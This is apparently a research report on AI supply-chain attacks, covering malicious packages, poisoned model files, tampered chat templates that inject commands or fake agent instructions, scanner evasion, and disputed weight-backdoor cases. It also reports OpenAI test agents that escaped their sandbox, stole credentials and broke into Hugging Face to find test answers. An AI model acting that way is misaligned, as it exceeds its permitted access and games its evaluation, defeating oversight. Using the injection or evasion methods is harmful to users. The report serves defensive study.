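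One victim was Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data for AI developers. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reports that its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. The concern was that thieves had taken personal data and details of how leading models are trained. The breach matters for He and colleagues' argument that outsiders can hardly reach the data for later training, because an intruder who can copy training data may also be able to change it, although the breach is not evidence that anyone tried.

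The attack was also part of a larger campaign, which Datadog Security Labs attributes to a group called TeamPCP. The group had already compromised several other projects, and three days later it hijacked Telnyx, a package for telephone services. According to PyPI, such campaigns run in a cycle in which malware steals a developer's publishing passwords, the attackers use them to put malware in that developer's packages, and those packages steal more passwords.

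### LiteLLM in October 2026

LiteLLM's developers tightened their release process after March. They began signing the ready-to-run images and let only an account tied to one office laptop publish releases, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. But on 21 October, an attacker used the new process to publish another malicious version.

The cause was a key that the team had accidentally posted in a public code repository in May. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's own analysis. The team noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key to an experimental internal platform. On 10 October the attacker used it to reach that platform and take a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, and from there obtained the tokens of two engineers. The team had just relaxed the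 laptop rule so that any two engineers could release a version together. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. (Early press reports blamed tokens left in log files, but LiteLLM later said that some of its statements during the investigation had been wrong.)

LiteLLM acknowledges that its own system built and signed the malicious version, so anyone who checked the signature would have found it valid. The same would happen if an attacker took over the system that signs a model's weights. But the build records named the source as "Berri-AI", while the real project is called "BerriAI", so a user who also compared the recorded source with the expected one could have rejected the file.

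The package was on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes and was downloaded roughly 49,000 times, according to Wiz. The ready-to-run images that had been safe in March also contained the malware this time, for about two and a half hours. LiteLLM's private version for business customers did not contain it.

This malware looked for login files for Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor as well as the usual passwords. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz connects this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services at a victim's expense. An attacker with this goal can start to profit the same day, without waiting for a backdoored model to receive its trigger.

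Broader attacks also affect AI packages. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages. One of the Python packages was mistralai, which programmers use to access the French company Mistral's models. LiteLLM noted this when it assured its users that it did not depend on the package.

PyPI now recommends a waiting period, such as three days, before installing any new release. That would have protected users from all the malicious Ultralytics and LiteLLM releases described here. It would not have protected everyone from the false PyTorch package, which was available for about five days. Waiting only works if somebody else installs the release and notices a problem. People noticed these attacks within hours because a machine crashed, a processor ran hot or two copies of the code did not match. A backdoor in a model's weights might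 cause no visible problem for months, so a waiting period would offer much less protection.

### Model files and add-ons

Like a software package, a model file in Python's pickle format can run code on the user's machine, though people may assume it contains only numbers. Pickle saves an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, and loading the file carries out those instructions in order. Some instructions call a function with inputs given in the file. Pickle needs these calls to rebuild complicated objects, but the function can also be one that runs commands on the user's machine. An attacker can add such a call to a working model, which may still load and answer questions as usual.

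The safetensors format stores model weights and has no instruction for calling a function. A safetensors file begins with a list of the name, dimensions, number type and position of each block of numbers. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves, which the loading program copies into memory. This protects users from code payloads in the weights file, but not from scripts that come with it or from weight backdoors.

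In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious pickle files on Hugging Face that had got past the site's scanner using a technique it called nullifAI. Whoever made the files had compressed them in an unusual format and left the list of instructions broken just after the malicious part. The scanner failed on the broken files and raised no warning. Python carries out pickle instructions as it reads them, so it would run the malicious part before reaching the error. ReversingLabs thought the files looked more like a test of the method than an active campaign. The files are good evidence that the scanner had a gap, but they do little to show that users were harmed.

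The false OpenAI "privacy-filter" repository of May 2026 was a more straightforward criminal operation. It delivered password-stealing software through a separate script, so switching to safetensors would not have protected anyone who ran the script. The page showed around 200,000 downloads, but that is not a reliable count of victims because anyone can automate downloads. The attacker had a reason to inflate the number, since repositories that look popular attract real users, and this one reached Hugging Face's trending list.

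Criminals have used add-ons for AI agents in the same way. In February 2026 the security company Koi Security reported 341 malicious "skills" on ClawHub, a site that offers extensions for the OpenClaw agent. Most of them tricked the user into installing malware by presenting it as required software. A skill can also contain written instructions for the agent, so an attacker could use one to mislead the model directly, much like a tampered chat template.

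### The break-in at Hugging Face

The intruders in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models were running with reduced safeguards during tests of their hacking ability, and that a research model never meant for release was mainly responsible.

The agents first attacked part of OpenAI's own supply chain. They were not supposed to have open internet access, so OpenAI gave them an internal server for installing software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents gained administrator access to that server in late June and ran their own commands on it. An administrator of such a server could normally also replace the packages that other projects install from it. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. On 8 July, agents found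 another weakness in the package service and reached the public internet.

The agents then went looking for answers to their test, and inferred that the solutions might be among the many datasets hosted on Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could change files on the site, and shared the credentials with other agents. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal internal files when they processed it. This was a supply-chain attack in reverse, because the malicious file harmed the hosting site rather than the people who download from it.

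By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. They had also downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of connected machines. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

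Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July and connected it to the break-in a day later. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face's conclusion that it had no evidence of changes to public models rests mainly on its own investigation, which outside forensic specialists supported. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and they concentrated on how the agents cooperated, according to Fortune (2026). Their analysis is therefore not a second audit of the files on the site.

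The finding is plausible because the agents were looking for test answers and would have gained nothing by altering somebody's model. But they had working credentials for accounts that could change files, and an intruder with different aims could have used those credentials to replace a model. OpenAI warns that human attackers may start to use groups of agents like these.

### Two readings of the record

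| Kind of tampering | Case | How the attacker got in | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code payload in a package | PyTorch test version, December 2022 | Registered an unclaimed name | About 5 days |
| Code payload in a package | Ultralytics, December 2024 | Tampered with the build cache, then used an old token | 1 to 12 hours for the releases with known times |
| Code payload in a package | LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stole publishing passwords through a security scanner | 2 hours 32 minutes, according to PyPI |
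| Code payload in a package and ready-to-run images | LiteLLM, October 2026 | Used a leaked key to take over the release process | About 1¾ hours (package), 2½ hours (images) |
| Code payload in a model file | nullifAI, February 2025 | Uploaded files that the scanner could not read | Not established |
| Code payload beside a model | "privacy-filter", May 2026 | Imitated an OpenAI release | Not established |
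| Code payload through an add-on | ClawHub skills, February 2026 | Uploaded them to a public site | Not established |
| None known in hosted models | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Used exposed credentials and software flaws | About 3 days |
| Weight backdoor | No confirmed malicious case | | |

The only known malicious case of the remaining kind, template tampering, is the set of three models that Malspark reported in November 2026.

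These cases can support either side of the argument about weight backdoors. People who consider the threat practical can cite them as proof that attackers can get the access they would need. The least certain part of the laboratory attacks was whether anyone would adopt the altered model. The LiteLLM attackers avoided that problem by hijacking a package people already used, and got more than 119,000 downloads in one morning. Malware on a model developer's machine might likewise reach the weights before the developer signs them.

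Sceptics can reply that attackers had this access and still chose ordinary malware. The same password-stealing program works against thousands of companies, and a criminal who can already run code on a victim's machine has little reason to wait for a backdoored model to receive its trigger.

That explanation fits the thieves in these cases, but not an attacker who wants lasting influence over a model. The argument from access is also incomplete. Controlling LiteLLM's releases gave attackers a way onto many machines, but LiteLLM does not distribute model weights, and nobody has reported that the attackers looked for any. Only the break-in at Hugging Face brought intruders close to a large collection of other people's models.

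Some attacks are also more likely to be discovered than others. FutureSearch found the March malware because its author had made a programming mistake, and Ultralytics users could compare the published code with the source. Altered weights are unlikely to be discovered in either way, so the lack of similar reports about weights is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with them.

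## Scans of public model repositories

Incident reports cover only attacks that somebody noticed, but a scan can find others because it applies the same checks to every upload on a site. On Hugging Face, each model has its own folder of files, called a repository. A scanning program goes through a list of repositories, downloads all or part of each file and looks for patterns that the program's author associates with attacks. Someone then usually reviews the matches.

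A scan's result depends on which patterns the scanner's developers thought to include. Hugging Face uses a tool called Picklescan to check pickle files, which can run code as they load. According to ReversingLabs, Picklescan relies on a list of dangerous functions. The security company Checkmarx found other functions that could also run code but were missing from the list, so a malicious file that used one of them would have counted as clean.

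This kind of scan can't find backdoors in a model's weights, because the harmful behaviour isn't stored as code or text. The documentation for *c4nary*, a free scanner for GGUF files released in 2026, states that the program never reads the weights and that a poisoned model's file has the same structure as a clean one.

Some matches are harmless files that security researchers upload to demonstrate flaws, and other people mistake them for malware. One Hugging Face user, Lionhearrtt, reported a 44-byte file as suspicious, then apologised on learning that it demonstrated a bug in a program for reading GGUF files. Malicious files can also remain available after they are flagged. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes files that ran commands, collected information from the user's machine and contacted outside servers. Anyone could still download them, although they were already labelled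 "unsafe".

### Five malicious models among 3.27 million

On 26 November 2026, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, of which 226,310 held GGUF files. Düzgün (2026) published the results the next day in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* on the Malspark website. Five models from two accounts were malicious, and they had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times.

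The larger campaign came from an account called Mir2k. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of the findings, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected companies to release soon. The other two held working "uncensored" models, each with a Windows trojan (a hidden program that gives an attacker control of a computer) inside the model file.

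A GGUF file begins with an index that gives the position of every block of weights. Programs that run the model read only those positions and ignore anything after the last block, so Mir2k stored the trojan there. The models loaded and answered questions as usual. Their chat templates were still clean, so nothing would start the trojan.

On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates. The new ones contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line for PowerShell, the Windows program that runs typed commands. Copying the line into PowerShell would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. The trojan could then steal saved passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes and webcam pictures, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

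This attack works only if the user runs the command that the model offers. Chatting with the model does not infect anyone, as the Russian outlet iXBT notes in *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). Copies of Mir2k files downloaded before 26 November also had a template that never offered the command. Still, many people ask a chatbot how to fix a computer problem and then paste in whatever it suggests.

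The second account, timdedid, targeted AI agents. It published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, under names advertising an uncensored model for hacking. If the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for any agent with PowerShell access to download and run a script. The user didn't have to copy anything if the agent could run commands without approval. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

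Only the timdedid models contained a backdoor in the strict sense, because the Mir2k templates had no trigger and affected every answer. Even so, the timdedid trigger was so common that most users would have typed it within a few minutes. The researchers who demonstrated template tampering kept their backdoors dormant, but these attackers seem to have wanted infections quickly.

The "2400+ Victims" in the title of Düzgün's post is misleading. The post itself says that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the number of affected users can be no higher than the download count. Of the 2,428 downloads, 1,946 were of the Mir2k models, and some of those came before the templates changed. The scan did not measure infections, and attackers can inflate download counts, as HiddenLayer suspected they had in the "privacy-filter" case.

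One researcher did the scan, and nobody has published a repeat of it. The press accounts all draw on the same post. All five models were still online on 27 November. 黃 reports that Hugging Face had removed them by 29 November, when the count stood at 2,807. If so, the company presumably accepted that these five were malicious, but the removal doesn't confirm that there were no others.

The count of five may be too low, because Düzgün's program probably did not read a separate template for every file. It read 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup, while Hugging Face already held 1.8 million GGUF files in April. An attacker could exploit this by putting a clean template in one file in a repository and a tampered one in another.

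A scan also shows a site only as it was on a single day. The Mir2k templates would have passed any inspection four days before Düzgün's scan. Until the templates changed, only a check for unexplained data at the end of the file would have caught those models.

### From demonstration to use in sixteen months

Template tampering is a laboratory attack on language models that has reached practice. Fogel (2025), of the security company Pillar Security, first demonstrated it in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* by altering the template of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini so that the model added a malicious script when someone asked for a web page. Fogel also noted that Hugging Face displayed the template from only the first GGUF file in a repository, so a user could check it, find nothing wrong and then download a different file with a tampered template.

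Pillar reported this to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later Hugging Face replied that it considered the issue a matter of how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability, and that it would make no immediate change. The makers of LM Studio, a popular program for running models at home, answered that users are responsible for choosing models they trust. Pillar published its findings on 9 July.

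That day was 505 days, or about sixteen and a half months, before Mir2k switched on its templates on 26 November 2026. *BadTemplate* and the larger study by Fogel and colleagues appeared in February 2026, between nine and ten months before Mir2k's attack. Both intervals end at the first known use, so the real ones are shorter if an earlier attack went unseen.

Earlier scans make a much shorter interval less likely but don't rule it out. *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson's January 2026 study for the software company Splunk, examined the templates in about 156,000 GGUF models. The differences between the templates had innocent explanations, such as adapting a model to a different program, and Hodgkinson called template poisoning "plausible but currently unexploited". That description was out of date by the end of November.

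Hodgkinson reduced all this material to about 50 templates worth inspecting. Three months later, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on Hugging Face. Different ways of counting may explain much of the difference. But Fogel and colleagues' backdoor added fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long, so grouping similar templates could hide a tampered one.

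Hodgkinson's program also downloaded only the first 20 megabytes or so of each file, and *c4nary* reads only the beginning when it checks models on the site. This makes it practical to scan files that are often several gigabytes long, but neither program would have found a trojan stored at the end.

The timdedid models closely followed the laboratory design. There is no evidence that the attacker had read the research, and the idea is simple enough that they could have had it independently. It is also unclear how well the attack worked. When Fogel and colleagues tested theirs on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, it succeeded 69% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B and 61% with Mistral-8B, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. The Qwen model often focused on the user's own task or ran out of space while still reasoning. The timdedid account used a much smaller model from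 the same family, which may have carried out the attack even less reliably.

In a laboratory test of the same method, Fogel and colleagues gave a tampered model control of a web browser and asked it to buy two items. In all four trials that reached the checkout page, the model sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server before filling in the form. It then completed the purchase, so the buyer would have had no reason to suspect anything.

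The Mir2k campaign combined template tampering with an older idea, hiding malware in a model file. In 2021, researchers on a project called EvilModel hid malware inside a model's weights by altering digits too small to affect its answers. Storing a program after the weights, as Mir2k did, is much easier. Düzgün found no earlier public report of pairing such a program with a template that the attacker activates later.

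This attack was unusually easy to move from the laboratory into practice. An attacker needs only a text editor and an account on a site that welcomes altered copies, and doesn't have to train a model, obtain a dataset or understand the weights. The Mir2k attack also delivered an ordinary password-stealing program, which criminals already knew how to profit from. The case is evidence that real attackers will use methods specific to language models. It is weaker evidence that they will go on to weight backdoors, which require more skill and usually take longer to make money.

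Because templates are readable text, Fogel and colleagues suggest scanning for any that check what the user wrote and then add their own instruction, a combination with few legitimate uses. Such a scanner would have caught both tampered files they examined. However, they expect that an attacker could defeat simple pattern matching by disguising the trigger or spreading the logic across the template.

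*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that splits its hidden logic between two files, a script that handles the model's answers and a settings file that the script reads. A scanner that checks each file separately finds nothing clearly wrong with either. The attack worked on fifteen systems, but it needs a secret key to be supplied on the machine where the model runs. An attacker who can put a key there may already have easier ways to compromise the machine.

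### Why published counts differ so much

Other scans have produced counts from zero to tens of thousands, largely because they counted different things. In early 2024 the software company JFrog reported roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that did something hidden and unwanted when a user loaded them. Most were apparently harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024), which relays an Ars Technica report. JFrog judged ten to be "truly malicious".

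JFrog thought researchers might also have made one of those ten, the model that worried the company most. It gave a remote computer full control of the user's machine. When JFrog ran it on a laboratory computer, the connection opened and nothing else happened. If researchers did make it, they were reckless, because they exposed strangers' computers to anyone who controlled the remote computer.

Later in 2024 the security company Protect AI said it had found more than 3,000 malicious files on Hugging Face. OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands Of Malicious Files To Hugging Face Repository* (2024) adds that some uploaders had set up accounts impersonating companies such as Facebook, Visa, SpaceX and Ericsson. One model, falsely presented as coming from the genetic-testing company 23andMe, contained code that searched for Amazon cloud passwords and had thousands of downloads before anyone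 spotted it.

Protect AI then became Hugging Face's scanning partner. By May 2026 it had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). Four million exceeds the number of public repositories Düzgün found six months later, so the company presumably counts versions of the same model separately or includes models that have since disappeared.

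*Models Are Codes* (2024), an academic study, reports far fewer. Its scanner, MalHug, found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, along with nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. The malicious code stole passwords, gathered information about the victim's machine or opened it to outside control. The two rates are

- Protect AI: 51,700 / 4,000,000 ≈ 1.3%, or one model in 77.
- MalHug: 91 / 705,000 ≈ 0.013%, or one model in 7,700.

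"Unsafe or suspicious" is a much broader category than "malicious", and a file can look suspicious just for using a risky function for a harmless purpose. The hundredfold gap is therefore unlikely to mean that Hugging Face became a hundred times more dangerous in two years.

The *c4nary* project changed how it described its findings. An earlier account, *Canary*, reported 24 "malicious templates" and no false positives after a scan of 185,000 models. A later scan of 192,032 repositories and 137,698 templates flagged 28 templates, and the project concluded that all of them appeared to be tests, demonstrations or research. It still reported no false positives, because each flagged template contained the dangerous construction that the scanner looks for, regardless of whether anyone meant harm.

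Of those 28 templates, 24 contained code that would run only in a program with a particular security flaw, which its developers fixed in 2024. Hugging Face's *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024) had examined GGUF templates soon after that flaw became public. The other four templates ran no code but changed the model's behaviour in response to what the user wrote. One of them, whose name included the word "test", added a link to the conversation and told the model not to mention its hidden instructions.

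Many of these counts come from firms that sell protection against the threat they are counting. Protect AI and JFrog sell scanning tools, and Pillar sells a product that looks for tampered templates. Düzgün and the *c4nary* project offer their scanners free, but they also benefit when people worry about GGUF files. These interests are a reason to prefer counts that list each malicious file, as Düzgün did, over totals that an outsider cannot check. They do not make a count wrong, and Splunk, which used its own product for the analysis, reported finding nothing.

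| Scan | Examined | Result | What it looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, via l33tdawg | Total not given | About 100 flagged, 10 judged malicious | Unwanted actions on loading |
| *Models Are Codes* | 705,000 models | 91 malicious | Malicious code |
| Protect AI, via The Next Web | Over 4 million models | 51,700 with issues | "Unsafe or suspicious" content |
| Hodgkinson | About 156,000 GGUF models | No attacks | Suspicious templates |
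| *c4nary* | 137,698 templates | 28 flagged, all apparently tests or research | Dangerous templates |
| Düzgün | 3,273,389 repositories | 5 malicious | Tampered templates and data hidden after the weights |

Scans also miss malicious files they are supposed to catch. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an upload from March 2026 that claimed to be a Qwen2 language model. It contained no weights, only a pickle file that would give an outsider control of the victim's computer. It stayed online for three days and was downloaded 108 times. Every scanner on the site had either reported no problem or not yet finished.

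The malicious command was in plain text, but the uploader had packed the file in an old format that PyTorch still accepts but the scanners could not read. Researchers had already published this way of evading scanners, so this may be another case of a research method being put to use. The report treats the upload as an attack, but somebody may only have been experimenting, because the repository belonged to an organisation page called LQCTestingSpace and the uploader added files to it repeatedly over two days. A simple size check would have exposed the file, which was about 30,000 times smaller than the model it was supposed to be.

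### What a clean scan can show about weight backdoors

Suppose that a share p of the models on a site contain a weight backdoor. Someone picks n models at random and runs a test that detects a share s of real backdoors and never flags a clean model. The test flags any one model with probability p·s, so the chance that it flags none of the n models is

(1 − p·s)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n·p·s).

If p is large enough to push this chance below 5%, a result with no matches would be surprising. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives n·p·s = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. The 95% upper bound on the share of backdoored models is therefore about

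3 / (n·s).

For a sample of 1,000 models, the bound depends heavily on how good the test is:

| Share of backdoors the test finds (s) | Upper bound on prevalence | Repositories, out of 3.27 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.34% | About 11,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | About 20,000 |
| 0.05 | 6% | About 196,000 |
| Close to 0 | No useful bound | Possibly all of them |

The 0.88 is the share of fixed-sentence backdoors that Microsoft's scanner found in its developers' own tests. An attacker who knew how the scanner worked would choose a backdoor that it detects poorly, so one of the lower rows is probably more realistic.

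The last row applies to all the scans above. They covered code, templates and file layout, so their s for weight backdoors is close to zero, and a larger n does not make up for that. Düzgün examined every public model on Hugging Face, and the result still puts no upper limit on how many have a backdoor in their weights.

Samples of 1,000 are also too small to find anything rare. The five models Düzgün found amount to about one in 45,000 of the repositories with GGUF files, so a random sample of 1,000 such repositories would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. To show that fewer than one model in 100,000 has a weight backdoor, researchers using a test with s = 0.5 would have to examine 600,000 random models and flag none.

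That would take a lot of computation with detectors that have to run each model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less, for the add-on weights known as adapters. It summarises each adapter's weights in 20 numbers, without running any model, and separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly in the paper's tests. Those tests used poisoned adapters that the researchers knew about, so they do not measure s for a stranger's upload.

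The formula also assumes that the test raises no false alarms. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about ten of 1,000 clean models, and a reviewer could not clear them by reading their weights, so the survey might end with ten unresolved cases and no usable bound.

The sample also has to be random. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) analysed the 4,023 most-downloaded of 555,755 repositories and reported a 2% margin of error. That margin would hold only for a random sample, and the most popular models come disproportionately from well-known developers, while most of the malicious uploads found so far were obscure. Even if the margin held, 2% of 555,755 is about 11,000 repositories, far more than the number of malicious models that JFrog or MalHug found.

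Popular models still deserve separate attention, because the share of users exposed to a backdoor can differ from the share of models that contain one. Several models on Hugging Face have more than ten million downloads each, according to *BadTemplate*, while Düzgün's five averaged fewer than 500. A survey meant to measure harm to users would therefore sample models in proportion to their downloads, though it would first have to account for attackers' ability to inflate download counts.

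## Disputed cases of tampering with a model's learned behaviour

Scans have not established an upper limit on how many public models contain a weight backdoor. A single proven case would show that the number is not zero, and people have cited several incidents as such a case.

A case must meet three conditions to count as proven. The model's weights must make it behave differently in some circumstance. There must be evidence that someone put that behaviour there on purpose, to harm or deceive the model's users. Those users must include real users, not only researchers.

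As of December 2026, no publicly documented case meets this standard. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), an October Help Net Security article on guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, describes tampered weights only in researchers' demonstrations. The timdedid models on Hugging Face had a trigger, an apparent malicious purpose and real downloads, but the attacker had tampered with their templates, not their weights.

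| Candidate | Conditional behaviour in the weights | Planted on purpose to do harm | Real users exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Yes, one false fact | On purpose, but as a demonstration | Possibly a few |
| DeepSeek-R1's insecure code, 2025 | Probably, as a change in the average | No evidence | Yes |
| Grok 4 and a jailbreaker's name, 2025 | Unclear, may come from web search | No evidence | Yes |
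| Grok 4 and its owner's opinions, 2025 | Partly, together with web search | No evidence, and xAI called it unintended | Yes |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | None reported | Alleged sabotage of training | No, according to ByteDance |
| Pravda network | Not shown | Deliberate propaganda, disputed effect | Yes |

In 2023, Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It uploaded the edited model, known as PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under a misspelling of the name of GPT-J's developer, EleutherAI. Mithril's intent is known because the company announced what it had done to draw attention to the lack of provenance for models. PoisonGPT was therefore a demonstration on a public site rather than an attack, even if a few strangers downloaded it.

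### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The most serious candidate comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights, to write code for 50 tasks. It varied only the description of the customer in the system prompt, for example by adding that the code was for a company based in Taiwan. It sent each combination of the 50 tasks and 121 descriptions five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model then graded the security of the code.

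With no added description in the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. The widely repeated "50%" comes from this comparison and refers to the relative increase, which is about 43%. In absolute terms, about eight more programs in every hundred were insecure.

On its own, the Tibet figure could be due to chance. Each description had 250 responses, so the gap from the baseline is about 2.2 standard errors if the responses are independent. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in about 3% of comparisons, and there were 120 descriptions to compare with the baseline. But CrowdStrike also found significant effects for Falun Gong and Uyghurs, and chance effects would not be expected to cluster on subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive.

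The grading is a smaller worry. CrowdStrike compared the grader with a human on 85 responses and found that the grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Random mistakes would tend to hide a difference between descriptions, and mistakes could create one only if the grader made more of them on certain kinds of code.

CrowdStrike also asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. DeepSeek-R1 produced a working site with sign-up forms and an administrator's panel, but the site never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the panel. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When they asked for a football fan club's site instead, the flaws were much milder.

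The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. It often planned the task in detail in its reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, without DeepSeek's app or online service, so an outside filter cannot have caused the refusals. CrowdStrike called the behaviour an "intrinsic kill switch". VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* went further and described the switch as "designed to abort execution".

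CrowdStrike said that it lacked the information to determine why the model wrote insecure code, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained it to do so. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek probably trained its models to be wary of certain subjects. The model may then have learned to associate those subjects with bad things in general, and written worse code when a prompt mentioned them. CrowdStrike compares this with emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in unrelated ways.

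The flaws fit this explanation better than sabotage. In one example, the code for a Tibetan financial institution contained passwords written directly into the program, an unsafe way of reading user data, and invalid PHP, which would not help an attacker because the program would not run. The trigger also adds only about eight vulnerable programs per hundred, whereas the backdoors in the laboratory experiments often worked on more than 90% of triggered inputs. However, an attacker who cared most about deniability might accept a low success rate, because occasional ordinary-looking mistakes are hard to blame on anyone.

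Researchers could test the innocent explanation by fine-tuning an unrelated open-weight model only to give cautious answers about Chinese politics, then checking whether its code became less secure. If it did, there would be little reason to suspect sabotage. CrowdStrike also tested prompts that mentioned the Islamic State but did not publish a separate result for them. If those prompts also produced worse code, the model would seem to be reacting to any group it had learned to treat negatively. Evidence for sabotage would include the same exploitable flaw appearing repeatedly, or training examples that paired politically sensitive names with insecure code.

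CrowdStrike also found much the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a Llama model on R1's responses. If the bias came from those responses, it passed to the smaller model through training data, and nobody needed to plant it there separately.

### A second study with different triggers

In May 2026 the defence contractor Booz Allen published a similar comparison of four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This time the main trigger was a statement that the code was for the US government. According to Fox News, Qwen's code had 130% more vulnerabilities under that condition, MiniMax's 20% more and DeepSeek's 5% more, while Kimi's stayed about the same. Booz Allen recommended that the US government ban Chinese models from government and infrastructure work.

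The technical appendix, Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, states that the models "did not generate backdoors". The researchers did find exploitable flaws, and found more on average when the trigger was present. However, because of refusals, only 1,016 of the 3,389 test runs (30%) received a vulnerability score, which is a problem for the comparison. If a model refuses some tasks more often when the trigger suggests that it is working for the US government, the scored programs will be a different mix from those in the baseline. The average can then change even if the model writes each program just as securely.

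Booz Allen also used the models online instead of running the weights itself. Whoever hosts a model can add hidden instructions or filters, so its behaviour online is weaker evidence about the weights. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China differed clearly from those of the comparison models, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not show this difference.

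Two outside experts disagreed about how much Booz Allen's study showed. Lukasz Olejnik, a senior research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the company had not published enough evidence to support its causal claims, and that real government staff were unlikely to write prompts like those in the study. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher formerly at RAND, found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that the developers had deliberately built sleeper agents with these triggers. He attributed the behaviour to a side effect of political fine-tuning. On Olejnik's point about unnatural prompts, he said that a coding agent reads whatever is in a project's files, and that a licence notice at the top of a file can reveal which agency owns the code.

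Olejnik's objection bears more on what caused the weakness than on whether it exposes anyone to harm. Even an accidental weakness could harm an agency whose name triggers it, and an attacker who discovered it could exploit it. But the two studies support each other less than their headlines suggest, because they used different triggers and different DeepSeek models, and the increase for the one developer they had in common was only 5% in the later test.

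### What government evaluations have tested

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. Its NIST page, which uses its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists assessing "the possibility of backdoors" in adversaries' systems among its duties. None of its published findings on Chinese open-weight models reports a backdoor.

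NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party as the US models did. These are weaknesses, but obeying anyone's instructions is different from having a backdoor with a secret trigger known to one attacker.

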